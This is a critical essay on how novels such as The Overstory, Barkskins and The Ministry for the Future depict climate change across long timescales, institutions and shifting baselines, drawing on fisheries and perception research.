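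Powers also tried to make the trees into characters, and described the book to The Nation as an attempt "to grant personhood" to the nonhuman. He drew on research into how trees exchange chemical signals and food, including the work of the ecologist Suzanne Simard, who helped inspire his botanist, Patricia Westerford. A forest whose trees warn and feed one another is easier to present as a community with aims of its own. But other ecologists have since questioned the evidence for some of these exchanges, so real forests may be less of a community than the one in the novel.

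### One chestnut, once a month

The book's best device for showing slow change is a series of photographs of one chestnut tree, introduced in the first chapter. In the mid-1800s, an immigrant named Jørgen Hoel plants six chestnuts on his Iowa farm, and only one survives. A later Hoel buys a Kodak camera and starts photographing the tree every month from the same spot. His descendants continue for generations, until Nicholas Hoel, an art student, comes home to find his family dead from a gas leak.

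Photographing a tree every month for seventy-five years would produce 900 pictures. At film speed, 24 pictures a second, they would run for under forty seconds, with each second covering two years. Neighbouring pictures look nearly the same, which is why nobody who walks past the tree every day sees it grow, but the growth is obvious over the whole sequence. Felix Hess did something similar for sound when he sped up his recordings of air pressure.

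Time-lapse needs a subject that stays in one place, such as a tree or a glacier, and it shows that something has changed without showing why. During the decades when the Hoels were taking their pictures, a fungus accidentally brought in on imported trees was killing nearly all the chestnuts in the eastern United States. A photograph of a dying chestnut would show its bare branches but not the shipment that carried the fungus.

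The Hoels' marriages, debts and deaths also happen outside the frame. Powers has to narrate them in ordinary prose, and without them a reader would have little reason to care about the pictures. The tree unifies the chapter, but most of the emotion still comes from the family's story.

A writer can follow a tree without also following a human family. *Tree: A Life Story* (2004), by David Suzuki and Wayne Grady, describes the 700-year life of one Douglas fir. But it is non-fiction, so it doesn't need a plot. The fir's life also gives the book a beginning and an end, which Bergthaller found missing from the story of the climate.

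### Three centuries of logging

Annie Proulx's *Barkskins* (2016) covers a similar length of time by replacing its characters as they die. It begins in 1693, when two poor Frenchmen, René Sel and Charles Duquet, arrive in New France, in what is now Canada, to clear land for a master. Duquet runs away and makes a fortune, and his heirs, who call themselves Duke, build a timber empire. Sel marries a Mi'kmaw woman, and many of their descendants work in lumber camps. In about 700 pages, or little more than two a year, Proulx follows both families to the present day, when glaciers are melting.

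This lets readers see consequences that the people responsible don't live to see or don't think about. De Bruyn (2016), in *Learning to Be a Species in the Anthropocene*, gives the example of Jinot Sel, an expert lumberman who travels to New Zealand with his employer. When the employer dies, the authorities wrongly accuse Jinot of murder and force him back into the camps, where he dies of an untreated infection. With the trees gone, floodwater rushes down the hillside and carries his body into the Pacific. Readers therefore already know the answer when, about a hundred pages later, the head of the Duke company asks, "what does happen to a hill with the trees removed?"

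Using two families also answers part of Malm and Hornborg's complaint about the word "humanity", because the Sels and the Dukes both help to destroy the forest but only the Dukes get rich from it.

The drawback is that few characters stay long. One small boy appears and dies of measles in the same sentence, along with his mother. De Bruyn quotes the *New York Times* critic Dwight Garner, who compared reading the book to "strolling around the world's largest ant farm", and replies that this may be the point. Proulx repeatedly describes people as a naturalist would describe animals. Settlers breed like mice or arrive like migrating pigeons, and a mother's curved smile reappears on her son. De Bruyn calls the result "species time". He thinks the rapid turnover of characters lets readers experience what it is like to be an animal that nobody remembers.

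The comparison with animals makes it easier to think of settlers as a population, but the larger claim is doubtful. A reader who forgets which Duke is which has learned something about how briefly each one mattered, but she is still one person reading a long book, and this doesn't tell her what it is like to be a species. De Bruyn's own example may also weaken his argument, because Jinot is one of the characters who last long enough for readers to know them.

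### Periods side by side

Maja Lunde's *The History of Bees* (2015, in English 2017) alternates between three main characters in three periods instead of following a crowd. William, an English seed merchant in the 1850s, is trying to design a better beehive. George keeps bees in Ohio in 2007, when colonies are starting to collapse. In China in 2098, Tao pollinates fruit trees by hand because the bees have gone.

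Alternating between periods like this makes them easy to compare. Lunde doesn't have to explain what George's bees are worth, because in Tao's chapters people do the bees' work. The novel also has enough space to give each of the three protagonists a family and a child to worry about.

But most of the catastrophe happens in the 91 years between George and Tao. A braided novel can skip the slow part of a catastrophe, just as a novel set wholly in the future can. Tao learns about the intervening years largely from library books, one of them by George's son. That book and the family line connect the periods much more neatly than the many causes of the bees' decline do.

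Timothy Clark's *The Challenge for Prose Narrative* (2019) identifies a further risk in T. C. Boyle's *A Friend of the Earth* (2000). In 1989–93, its hero, Ty Tierwater, sabotages logging machinery to save forests. By 2025, storms have flattened the forests, and he is a bitter old man who looks after a rock star's endangered animals. The contrast shows how little a local protest can do about a global problem. But readers see the effort and then the ruin, with nothing in between, so Clark thinks the book makes Tierwater's kind of activism look more futile than it was. He expected the real 2020s to fall somewhere between Boyle's two periods, which was a sensible guess. The world had a little over eight billion people in 2025, for instance, while Boyle's has eleven and a half billion.

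Will Self turns the gap into a joke in *The Book of Dave* (2006). A divorced London taxi driver writes down his grievances and buries them, and about five hundred years later the people of a drowned England treat them as scripture. They call their chief priest the supreme driver, although they have no cars. Clark admires the absurd disproportion between the act and its result, but he points out that the novel too avoids the question of what anyone could do now.

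### Saying "we"

A novelist can also let a group tell its own story. In Imbolo Mbue's *How Beautiful We Were* (2021), an American oil company poisons the land and water of Kosawa, a fictional African village. A group of children who grow up there narrate many of the chapters as "we", and still do so as adults decades later.

A plural narrator can outlive its members, as Mbue's "we" does when a child dies. With a plural narrator, no single character has to represent everyone the company has harmed, the way Animal does in Sinha's novel. But "we" is poorly suited to conveying private motives, since people usually decide to leave home or fall in love as individuals. Mbue therefore alternates the children's chapters with others narrated by Thula, who comes to lead the resistance, and by members of her family.

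The children of Kosawa can plausibly say "we" because they drink the same water and have the same enemy, while humanity as a whole has neither in common.

A novel about a group can still have a single protagonist. Laline Paull's *The Bees* (2014) takes place almost entirely among honeybees, but Paull tells it from the viewpoint of one worker, Flora 717. Tom Comitta instead assembled *The Nature Book* (2023) from other novelists' descriptions of nature. It has no human characters, and so none of the human relationships that usually move a novel along, and its pace is very slow.

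### Is fiction built for human scale?

Some critics think these compromises come from the form itself. Clark, in *Derangements of Scale* (2012), tested the idea on Raymond Carver's short story "Elephant" (1988). The narrator, a working man, keeps sending money to his brother, mother, daughter, son and former wife. He resents it at first but comes to accept it. At the end, a colleague who hasn't paid for his car gives the narrator a lift in it, and the narrator urges him to drive faster.

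Clark reads the story at three scales. On the scale of one family over several years, it is about a generous man. On the scale of the United States over several decades, it is about how badly the economy treats working people. On the scale of the whole Earth over six hundred years, from 1688 to 2288, the important things are the cars and the number of separate households that the narrator's money supports. His brother's promise to drive fifty miles a day to a new job is hopeful in the first reading but part of the damage in the third. Clark writes that a person becomes more "thing-like" as the scale grows.

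Clark argues that the three readings conflict and that critics usually stop at the second. He doesn't claim that the largest scale gives the correct reading. The narrator's generosity is still real, and Clark admits that treating people as quantities of fuel and waste is almost too brutal.

Still, Clark, not Carver, supplies the six centuries in this experiment. The experiment shows that a reader can find planetary consequences in a story about a man and his relatives, but suggests that very few would do so unprompted.

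McGurl (2011) considers a much longer timescale in *The New Cultural Geology*. He starts with the Old Man of the Mountain, a granite outcrop in New Hampshire in which people saw the face of a wise old man. It served as the state's emblem until it collapsed in May 2003. McGurl prefers the stone, "the thing that simply does not care", to the tree, which he says environmentalists like as a symbol partly because it is upright and has limbs, as a person does.

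By this standard, *The Overstory* is an easy case. Trees grow, reproduce and die, and Powers gives some of them personalities. The rocks in *Das Rad* are also poor examples of indifference, because they talk. Clark reports that McGurl thinks the realist novel "eddies in an unheroic present" and looks to genre fiction, especially horror, to show such differences of scale.

Other critics think the human scale is a strength. Erin James, whom Clark discusses, argues that when a novel absorbs readers in a place as its inhabitants feel it, they learn how other people experience their surroundings. Clark replies that climate change is largely invisible from the inhabitants' point of view. The literary scholar Ian Baucom is more hopeful about combining scales. De Bruyn explains that Baucom disagrees with Chakrabarty and believes fiction can let readers experience several ways of being human at once.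 One of his examples is Sonmi-451, a clone in David Mitchell's *Cloud Atlas* who shares her biology with other Sonmis, lives under clouds of pollution and wants to be free.

Powers gives some support to both sides. Like Ghosh, he treats literary fiction's focus on the individual as a fairly recent habit, telling Wyatt that it goes back only 150 to 200 years. But even knowing this, he couldn't write the novel about trees that he had first imagined.

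The two sides are partly talking about different lengths of time. *Barkskins* covers more than half of Clark's six centuries, so a novel can clearly reach that far if its author accepts that many characters will die along the way. No family saga could reach back to the formation of McGurl's granite. Climate change involves both timescales, but people burn the fuel and first suffer for it within a few centuries, and a family, a company or a chestnut tree can last that long.

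A novel can span centuries more easily than it can connect a disaster to the people who caused it. In *Barkskins*, people cut down the trees on a hill and the same hill washes away, so Proulx only has to continue the story until the damage appears. A saga about the bookkeeper's descendants could cover just as many years without ever reaching a flood traceable to her.

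## Can a novel tell the story of policy and institutions?

A novelist who can't connect the bookkeeper with a flood can still write about the people trying to prevent the next one. A policy suits a plot better than warming does, because somebody proposes it, others oppose it, and it passes or fails on a particular day. But most of this happens in meetings, which can be hard to make into a plot. Kim Stanley Robinson, an American science fiction writer, told Gordon (2020), in *Kim Stanley Robinson Bears Witness to Our Climate Futures*, that novelists find work boring because it mostly consists of repeating things that go right, and "only when things go wrong do you have a plot". The meetings in his novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) can supply a plot because a good deal goes wrong in them.

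### A heat wave and an office in Zurich

The book has 106 chapters, most of them short, and covers the years from 2025 to 2053. In the first, a heat wave hits Uttar Pradesh in northern India and the electricity fails. Frank May, an aid worker, takes refuge in a lake with the people of his town, but the water is hotter than their bodies, and by morning everyone else is dead. The heat wave kills some 20 million people. *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews The Ministry for the Future* describes the opening as what may be the most harrowing passage in Robinson's fiction.

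The other main character, Mary Murphy, runs a United Nations agency in Zurich whose job is to defend the interests of future generations, animals and rivers. The agency has a small budget and a lot of bureaucracy.

Robinson intersperses the chapters about Frank and Mary with many kinds of document. An Indian pilot describes spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun, and never appears again. Robinson also includes meeting notes, essays on economics, arguments between two unnamed speakers, and a chapter that is just a list of some 200 environmental projects. A photon and a carbon atom each narrate a chapter in the form of a riddle.

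In *Response* (Robinson, 2021), a reply to his critics, Robinson traces these last chapters to the "it-narratives" of eighteenth-century England, in which a coin or a violin narrated its travels. He suspects the genre died out because objects can do so little. But a carbon atom can go where no human narrator could. Robinson's atom spends geological ages as carbon and carbon dioxide before people lock it away in the mineral magnesium carbonate.

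Robinson's editor had suggested writing a docudrama, and Robinson told Gordon that he was stuck until he thought of inventing eyewitness accounts. A witness who looks back after ten years can skip most of that time and say what turned out to matter. This is a practical way to narrate slow change, which is hard to dramatise because a scene has to unfold in roughly real time.

### What the carbon coin pays for

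Much of the book follows one policy. Chapter 42, which the website Green Stories reprinted as *The Carboni*, consists of notes on a Friday meeting. Janus Athena, the ministry's AI expert, and Dick Bosworth, its economist, explain to Mary why governments do so little for future generations. Economists usually count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today, and they call the yearly reduction the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, $1 million of storm damage a hundred years from now counts as only about $7,600 today, so spending $10,000 to prevent it looks wasteful.

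Janus Athena proposes a digital currency, the carbon coin. Anyone who kept a tonne of carbon out of the air for an agreed time, typically a century, would earn one coin and could exchange it for dollars or euros. The world's central banks would create the coins, guarantee a minimum price and back them with hundred-year bonds. Investors could sell the bonds early, so they could profit without waiting a century. A rising carbon tax would penalise people who went on burning fuel.

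The coin provides a connection between small private acts and the state of the planet, which Bergthaller found missing from climate stories. If the bookkeeper had given up her car, her eighty tonnes would have earned her roughly eighty coins to spend, even though nobody could ever measure the effect on the weather.

However, a certifier would have to believe that she would otherwise have driven. An oil company might claim coins for a field it never meant to drill. Robinson expects some cheating. Blue Mass Group's *from Ministry for the Future by Kim Stanley Robinson* (2021) quotes a passage in which the central banks have to pay for a verification bureaucracy "so vast no single bank could afford it".

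Robinson took the idea from a paper by Delton Chen, but his version is a greater threat to the dollar. In the novel, Janus Athena predicts that the coin will probably replace the dollar as the world's benchmark currency. Chen said in Kanebridge News' *Could a 'Carbon Coin' Save the Planet?* that people couldn't buy things with his coin, so it shouldn't endanger the dollar. Robinson's change gives the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, a better reason to reject the coin.

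### How the bankers come round

The head of the Federal Reserve refuses because she thinks her job is to protect the dollar. Mary then visits the heads of other central banks, who also refuse. As SuperSummary's *The Ministry for the Future* recounts, they change their minds only after a flood has destroyed Los Angeles, another heat wave has killed many people, and the ministry has launched a social network that lets users manage their money without using banks. They work out the terms of the coin with Mary but then take no action.

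One night a bomb destroys the ministry's offices. Mary hides in the Alps until her guards take her over a glacier to a secret air force base, where the seven members of the Swiss government are waiting. Attackers have also cut the Swiss banks off from their records of who owns which account. Mary tells the ministers to join other small, rich countries in backing the coin.

By 2043 a coalition of central banks is paying out coins. A new government in Arabia has removed the Saudi royal family and applies for coins in return for leaving its oil in the ground. Speculators try to manipulate the currency, as SuperSummary notes. A farmer threatens to divorce her husband unless he joins a scheme for storing carbon in soil, and some years later the coins cover two years of their expenses.

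Robinson makes this process suspenseful partly by opening with the heat wave. When a banker turns Mary down, readers already know what another bad summer could do. Carbon dioxide levels keep rising while the officials hesitate, so each delay makes the danger worse. The bomb is a standard thriller reversal, but it also gives the Swiss government its own reason to listen to Mary.

The ministry also threatens the central bankers' independence, as Green (2021) explains in *Can the World's Bankers Really Save the Climate?*. If the private banks crash, governments can rescue them on condition that legislatures get more control. Mary's allies in government could also limit the central banks' independence directly. The bankers therefore have to weigh accepting an odd new currency against losing the freedom to refuse such proposals.

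Even the meeting notes are sometimes funny. Bosworth remarks that economists regard rewards and penalties as the same thing, since both are incentives. Mary swears at him and compares the two to a kiss and a kick. The exchange shows why the plan needs both a coin and a tax, and that she is losing patience with both her experts.

### A novel compared with a climate model

*From Climate Model to Climate Fiction* (Shields, 2025) describes the book as "operative" literature. The Soviet writer Sergei Tretyakov coined the term, and the German critic Walter Benjamin took it up in 1934. Roughly, it means writing meant to change the situation it describes. Benjamin thought this required new forms as well as sound politics, and his example was Bertolt Brecht, who interrupted his plays to make audiences think.

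Shields points out that a climate projection can stop itself from coming true by frightening governments into cutting emissions. He thinks a novel about the future can work in the same way, by making an abstract projection vivid enough to act on. He collected the carbon dioxide figures in Robinson's novel and plotted them against a 2012 scenario from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which greenhouse gases level off at around 450 parts per million. The two lines run close together at first. Then Robinson's drops from 475 to 451, which Shields interprets as the characters escaping the fate in the scenario.

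But the 450 scenario was already hopeful, since in it governments act. The OECD's warning was its baseline scenario, in which governments carry on as before. The OECD curve also covers other greenhouse gases, while Robinson's figures are for carbon dioxide alone. A larger difference is that a scientist can change the emissions in a climate model and rerun it to see what follows, whereas Robinson chose both the policy and its result. His future history, a form some AI forecasters also use, can show how a carbon coin might work but can't test whether it would.

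Shields's second argument is about scale. Since nobody can perceive a hyperobject whole, Robinson switches between one person's story, a group narrating as "we" and a summary of world events, and leaves readers to fit them together. This argument is more convincing than the first because Robinson puts the different scales side by side in the text, whereas Clark had to supply a six-century timescale himself when he read Raymond Carver's story about a man and his relatives.

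Finally, Shields thinks the riddles remind readers that they depend on things that don't care about them, such as the sun. Maria Dębińska, whose reply accompanies his essay, finds the riddle chapters mostly didactic. She says no mystery is left once a reader has guessed that the speaker is a photon.

The novel's influence on the real world is a separate question. According to Trellis, campaigners have been planning a real demonstration of a carbon currency. *While Western central banks hesitate on climate, China's acts* (Larsen and Jackson, 2025) found that, of the four largest central banks, only China's was intervening directly on climate. The Chinese central banker is also the most receptive in the novel, but this is weak evidence that anyone in Beijing took the idea from Robinson.

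### Does the opposition give way too easily?

*The Ministry for the Future by Kim Stanley Robinson*, a review on the blog Wrong Questions by a fan of his earlier work, calls the book the "least novel-like of his novels." The reviewer struggled with it, taking nearly a month to finish it fifty pages at a time. The critic Phil Christman, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Protagonist Earth*, judged it a failure as a novel but a valuable compendium of research.

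Green, a political scientist, thinks Robinson "wishes away the obstructionism of the powerful" by inventing a new banking system, and she sees no mass movement in the book. Robinson answered the second objection by listing thirteen chapters with riots, strikes, occupations and other mass action. This doesn't answer the first, because Green also wanted to see how companies and their political allies would resist the people pushing for change. Oil companies, which other writers cast as villains, appear in the book partly as contractors willing to pump seawater onto Antarctica.

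Wrong Questions makes a more damaging version of the complaint, that Robinson writes as if "the people" all wanted the same good things and only the rich stood in the way. During the Covid pandemic, many ordinary people protested against measures meant to protect them, but the novel shows little popular opposition of that kind. It portrays violent opponents mostly as cranks. In Bryan Alexander's *Our Ministry for the Future reading*, one reader who lives in a small town didn't believe that the people of a Montana town would agree to abandon it for the sake of the climate.

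The opposition has some successes, as when an assassin kills the ministry's lawyer late in the story. But the reader learns far more about Mary's arguments than about those of anyone who sincerely thinks she is wrong. This weakens the institutional plot, because the novel does little to test her policies against intelligent, well-meaning opponents.

In *The Ministry of the Future* (Farrell, 2021), an online seminar on the novel, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò points out a different imbalance. After the heat wave, Indians throw out their government and reorganise their farms, while the destruction of Los Angeles leads mainly to a new financial instrument. Robinson replied that he wanted both kinds of change and that neither would be enough alone.

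### Violence offstage

People other than bankers and voters also make decisions in the novel. Frank, unable to forget the heat wave, seizes Mary on her way home and holds her at gunpoint in her flat. He tells her that, from the point of view of future generations, about a hundred people are mass murderers, and that her ministry should have a secret "black wing" to deal with them. She later learns from her deputy, Badim, that it already has one.

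In the novel, a group called the Children of Kali assassinates people it holds responsible for emissions. On Crash Day, drones bring down sixty passenger jets, killing thousands of people. Most people then stop flying. The blog Wrong Questions doubts that the public would react so calmly.

Robinson never makes clear how much of the violence Badim ordered. He told Lykkeberg (2025), in *To Capture the Present Moment*, that he wanted readers to imagine themselves running the black wing and decide what they would authorise. He also said he would now add a couple of chapters to distinguish sabotage, which he defends, from murder, which he thinks is always wrong.

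This works well as a moral puzzle, but it makes the story of the coin hard to interpret. By the time the bankers agree, they have heard Mary's arguments and watched a city flood and planes crash. A reader can't tell whether the bankers would have agreed without the crashes. If they wouldn't have, the meetings that take up so much of the book mattered little.

The economist Suresh Naidu, another contributor to the seminar, admires how improvised Robinson's transition is. He compares it to the growth of welfare states, which also came out of compromises, clever administration and luck. But he remarks that Robinson's bureaucrats answer only to their own consciences and the occasional threat from a radical. Mary greatly changes how people live, but they cannot vote her out of office.

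### In defence of explaining things

Creative writing teachers often tell students to "show, don't tell". In *"Show Don't Tell" Is a Zombie Idea*, a remark posted on a website for writers, Robinson says that the English translation of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* discredited this rule decades ago, but that it persists. He finds worn-out plots boring and thinks the interesting part of fiction is usually the exposition, which he defines as writing about "whatever is not us". Shaun Duke's *Kim Stanley Robinson and Exposition (or, No More James Patterson, Please)* (2014) reports a talk in which Robinson called exposition the bedrock of science fiction, since a writer has to explain a world that doesn't exist.

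The chapters on the carbon coin give him some support. The Friday meeting is nearly all explanation, yet it moves along because Janus Athena wants approval and Mary is hard to convince. The list of 200 projects has no character who wants something. Exposition seems to hold a reader's attention when one character is asking for something that another might refuse.

Wolfe also defends Robinson's digressions and compares critics of them to people who complain that a jazz soloist has left the melody behind. He connects the method with two earlier writers. In the *U.S.A.* trilogy of the 1930s, John Dos Passos interrupted the stories of twelve invented Americans with newspaper headlines, scraps of popular songs and short biographies of real people such as Henry Ford. John Brunner adapted the technique in *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), a novel about an overcrowded world in 2010, using advertisements,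 slogans and bits of news. Wolfe says he still remembers the documentary chapters of *U.S.A.* better than the rest of the trilogy.

These collages put public events next to private lives and mostly leave readers to guess how one affects the other. Robinson more often explains the connection, which makes his book clearer but can also make it feel didactic.

### *The Deluge* and *Termination Shock*

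Stephen Markley's *The Deluge* (2023) covers the years 2013 to 2040 in some 900 pages. Its main characters include a geologist, an ecoterrorist, an activist named Kate Morris and the chief of staff of a Senate climate committee, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Deluge*. Markley imitates magazine articles, including a *Vanity Fair* profile of Morris, and ends some chapters with a rush of news items. He told Koczwara (2023), in *The Enormity of It All*, that the crisis was too big for one character's point of view.

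Markley gives the opposition more success than Robinson does. The Press Herald review notes that attempts to pass climate laws fail because the parties are so polarised. This is closer to what Green wanted, but it also makes the book long, with many characters to keep track of. Daughter Number Three (2023) quotes a *Los Angeles Times* review complaining that characters vanish for up to a hundred pages, so Markley has to keep explaining what they have been doing.

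Neal Stephenson's *Termination Shock* (2021) leaves out most of the meetings that policy-making requires. A Texan billionaire builds an enormous gun and starts firing sulphur into the stratosphere to cool the planet, without waiting for any government's permission. The cooling would help some countries and might disrupt the monsoon in others, so governments have to respond to something that one man has already done. This gives Stephenson a culprit, a machine and a place to attack, so his plot moves faster than that of Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, in which Mary Murphy spends years persuading people to reach an agreement.

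## How do stories show a decline that people have stopped noticing?

The heat wave that opens *The Ministry for the Future* kills 20 million people, so nobody in the novel can overlook it. Fish stocks usually shrink and winters warm without any such event. Each generation compares the present with what it remembers, which is already worse than what the previous generation remembered, so it takes a worse state as normal. This is called the shifting baseline.

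The biologist Daniel Pauly described how people stop noticing a decline in a one-page note about fisheries in 1995. He had noticed that fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as natural and measured later losses against them. When younger scientists took over, there were fewer fish, and they measured from that lower number. Pauly argued that this led them to underestimate the damage and to aim too low when they tried to repair it.

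Suppose a bay holds 100,000 tonnes of cod and loses 2% of what is left every year. After twenty years, about 66,800 tonnes remain, and a scientist who has worked there all that time retires and reports that a third of the cod has gone. Her successor sees the stock fall to 44,600 tonnes over the next twenty years and also reports a loss of a third. The next scientist sees it fall to 29,800 tonnes and reports the same. Each report is correct, but the bay has lost 70% of its cod in sixty years. If the third scientist persuades the government to restore the stock to its level when she started, the recovery will stop at less than half of the original stock.

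The mistake in this example happens when one scientist replaces another and doesn't ask what came before, or doesn't believe the answer, so nobody has to forget anything. Pauly's note includes a story about a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets, because he couldn't sell them. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly complains that many fisheries scientists dismiss such information as anecdotal. The grandfather's story can't establish how many tuna there were, but there were evidently enough to be a nuisance. It also uses a technique of fiction, because a reader who knows what bluefin tuna costs today sees a significance in the catch that the fisherman had no reason to see.

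### What older people remember

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages judged the state of nature. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 showed a clear difference between older and younger people. In 55 of those, older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a better state or reported more change.

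The pattern was most consistent for fish and other natural resources, appearing in 22 of 23 clear results. For climate, it appeared in 24 of 31 clear results, but another 11 were unclear, so it appeared in only 57% of all the climate measures. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result but not its size. All the studies questioned people once instead of following them as they aged. Older people may remember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, since nearly all the places studied really were deteriorating.

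*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* points out that a baseline can also shift within one person's life. If that happened to the bay's scientists, they would miss more of the decline than in the example, because each would also lose track of her own starting point.

### Five years to get used to the weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used Twitter to estimate how quickly people stop remarking on unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those with weather words in each county each week. They then compared each week's temperature with the average for the same place and time of year in 1981–1990. Because some counties had warmed a good deal since then while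 others had hardly warmed or had even cooled, they could test whether people who had already had several unusual years said less about the next one.

People commented less on unusual weather as it recurred. In cold weather, a week 3°C below the old average drew extra comment at first, but not after about five years of similar weeks. People seemed to judge the weather mainly against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier. Comment on unusually hot, humid weeks faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

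However, people still minded the weather. The researchers also measured mood by comparing positive and negative language in tweets that didn't mention the weather. Mood was worse in unusually cold weeks and in hot, humid ones, even after five to ten years of such weeks. A woman in her sixth hot August might be short with her colleagues but not think to mention the heat.

People can miss even a very large change if it is steady and their baseline moves with it. Suppose the planet keeps warming at its current rate of 0.27°C a decade, and people compare each year with the weather four years earlier. Each year will seem about 0.1°C warmer than usual, even a century from now, after another 2.7°C of warming. Ordinary variation between years will often hide a difference that small. Moore and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions.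 On average, 26% of years this century were cooler in the simulations than people would have expected.

Tweets show what people think is worth mentioning, so someone who is bored with the heat may still know that the planet is warming. Moore and colleagues also looked only at average temperatures, and they suggest people may find it harder to get used to fires and floods.

Pauly's scientists misjudged the past, but people can also misjudge the present when something changes slowly, even over a much shorter time. In an experiment from *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, 201 people each watched a picture of a couch that gradually changed colour, without knowing that it could. When they picked out its colour immediately afterwards, they tended to choose an earlier one.

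### The frog

Writers often illustrate unnoticed decline with a frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils. The story is false as biology. In *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) put bullfrogs one at a time into a metal container with a half-open lid and slowly warmed it. All 15 fully hydrated frogs climbed out, at an average body temperature of 35.9°C, and slower heating made no difference. Eight of the 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed in and died.

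Modern biologists reject the legend that a frog will stay in water as it slowly heats up. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog would stay in the warming water if he had first removed its brain. In the 1870s two German experimenters reported that frogs stayed in the water if they heated it slowly enough.

The frog in the story is also a poor comparison for people, because it feels comfortable until it dies. The Americans on Twitter were in a worse mood and had only stopped talking about the reason.

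### A lake that no longer freezes

Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze hard enough for skating and hockey. *Informing the Boiling Frog* recounts how a student named Grace Liu searched old local newspapers and talked to long-term residents. She found that skating there had declined sharply over the past century and that people missed it. Princeton had lost its winter skating to climate change without any spectacular floods or fires.

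Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether a yes-or-no record of this kind makes warming look more serious. Participants read about a fictional town and saw either a graph of its winter temperatures over the years or a chart of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the two sets of data so that the trend was equally strong in both.

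In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more than those who saw the temperatures did. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group. The lake group even thought the temperature had risen more. The result held with real records.

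They then asked another 398 people whether they saw a sudden shift in the data and, if so, in which year. People shown the yes-or-no chart were more likely to see one, and they agreed more about when it had happened. The trend was actually gradual, so the chart makes people take a real change more seriously partly by making them see a sudden shift that isn't there.

In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey explains that when a lake stops freezing, it has crossed a threshold, and "something that used to happen no longer does." He recommends charts of white Christmases for the same reason. The experiments measured only what people thought of the change, and the researchers leave it to later work to test whether such charts lead anyone to act.

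Novelists can show a gradual decline more easily than scientists can. A scene in which a father takes his daughter's skates to the lake and brings them home unused is more engaging than the detail that the ice melted a few days early. Readers who know what the skates are for can understand the scene without an explanation of warming.

### The stars over Los Angeles

Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Sower* (1993) is the diary of Lauren Olamina, who lives in a walled neighbourhood near Los Angeles. It begins in July 2024, on her fifteenth birthday. In the first entry, her stepmother, Cory, says that the city lights used to be so bright that people could hardly see the stars. Cory would like the lights back, but Lauren says she would "rather have the stars".

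Butler shows the whole shifting baseline in half a page by putting a narrator who doesn't remember the lights beside a woman who does. Lauren, the narrator, can't miss them because she never saw them. She also has a point about the stars, so the scene doesn't become an old person's complaint that everything has got worse.

Elsewhere Butler shows the decline through objects that are no longer useful. In an entry mainly about water, which costs several times as much as petrol, Lauren mentions that almost nobody except arsonists and the rich buys petrol any more, and that old cars are rusting in driveways while people strip them for metal and plastic. She sees the cars as junk, but a reader who drove to work that morning will probably pause at the sentence.

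A diary suits this method because a diarist has little reason to explain what she considers ordinary. Lauren records prices, thefts and shootings as they come up, and no entry marks the day society collapsed. She does explain more than a real girl would in a private notebook. She is also unusually alert, and packs an emergency bag and studies edible plants while many of the adults wait for the good times to return. Butler needs someone that watchful to keep the record, but this means that the people who have stopped noticing are mostly those around Lauren.

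### A later observer

In William Gibson's *The Peripheral* (2014), the character who can see the whole decline lives after it. Wilf Netherton is a publicist in a thinly populated twenty-second-century London. He can talk to Flynne Fisher, who lives in a poor American town some seventy years earlier, and he eventually tells her about what his contemporaries call the jackpot. It killed 80% of humanity over about forty years. There were droughts, failed crops, epidemics and antibiotics that no longer worked, but no single great disaster, and it had "no particular beginning and no end".

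The jackpot in William Gibson's *The Peripheral* is about as close as popular fiction comes to defining an agentless catastrophe. It isn't wholly free of blame, because a small class of very rich people survived it and ended up running what was left.

Netherton's explanation also changes how readers understand the earlier chapters about Flynne. Her family struggles to pay for her mother's medicine, and making illegal drugs is one of the few good businesses in town. Flynne treats this as ordinary life, and readers may have taken it for the usual setting of a near-future thriller. They now have reason to see it as an early part of the jackpot.

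The weakness is that Netherton has to explain the jackpot in a speech. Gibson shows the time before the worst of it and the time after, but he doesn't show the forty years in between, much as Lunde's novel doesn't show the loss of the bees. When a later observer explains what all the small events added up to, readers don't live through those events themselves.

### Children who know whom to blame

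John Lanchester's *The Wall* (2019) is set in a Britain that has built a wall around its entire coast after a disaster called the Change. The sea has risen and no beaches are left anywhere in the world. Joseph Kavanagh, the narrator, was born after the Change and has to spend two years guarding the wall against the Others, the name everyone uses for people who arrive by boat.

Kavanagh has never known beaches, but he knows that his parents' generation lost them. He and his friends can hardly speak to their parents, who are ashamed. This is the reverse of what happened to Pauly's scientists, because these young people know what was lost before their time and resent their parents for it.

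Kavanagh doesn't notice how cruel his country has become. Others who get over the wall and are caught can avoid being sent back to sea by becoming "Help", unpaid servants. He considers this normal. Lanchester has him describe it in the same flat tone he uses for the cold and the food, and relies on the reader to be appalled. Kavanagh understands this cruelty better once the authorities put him out to sea.

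### When the reader has no better memory

Butler and Lanchester set their novels in the future, so their readers can compare the world of the novel with the one they know. Lanchester's readers in 2019 knew what a beach was, so they would notice that the beaches in his novel were gone. A novelist who writes about the present doesn't have this advantage, because readers are as used to current conditions as the characters are.

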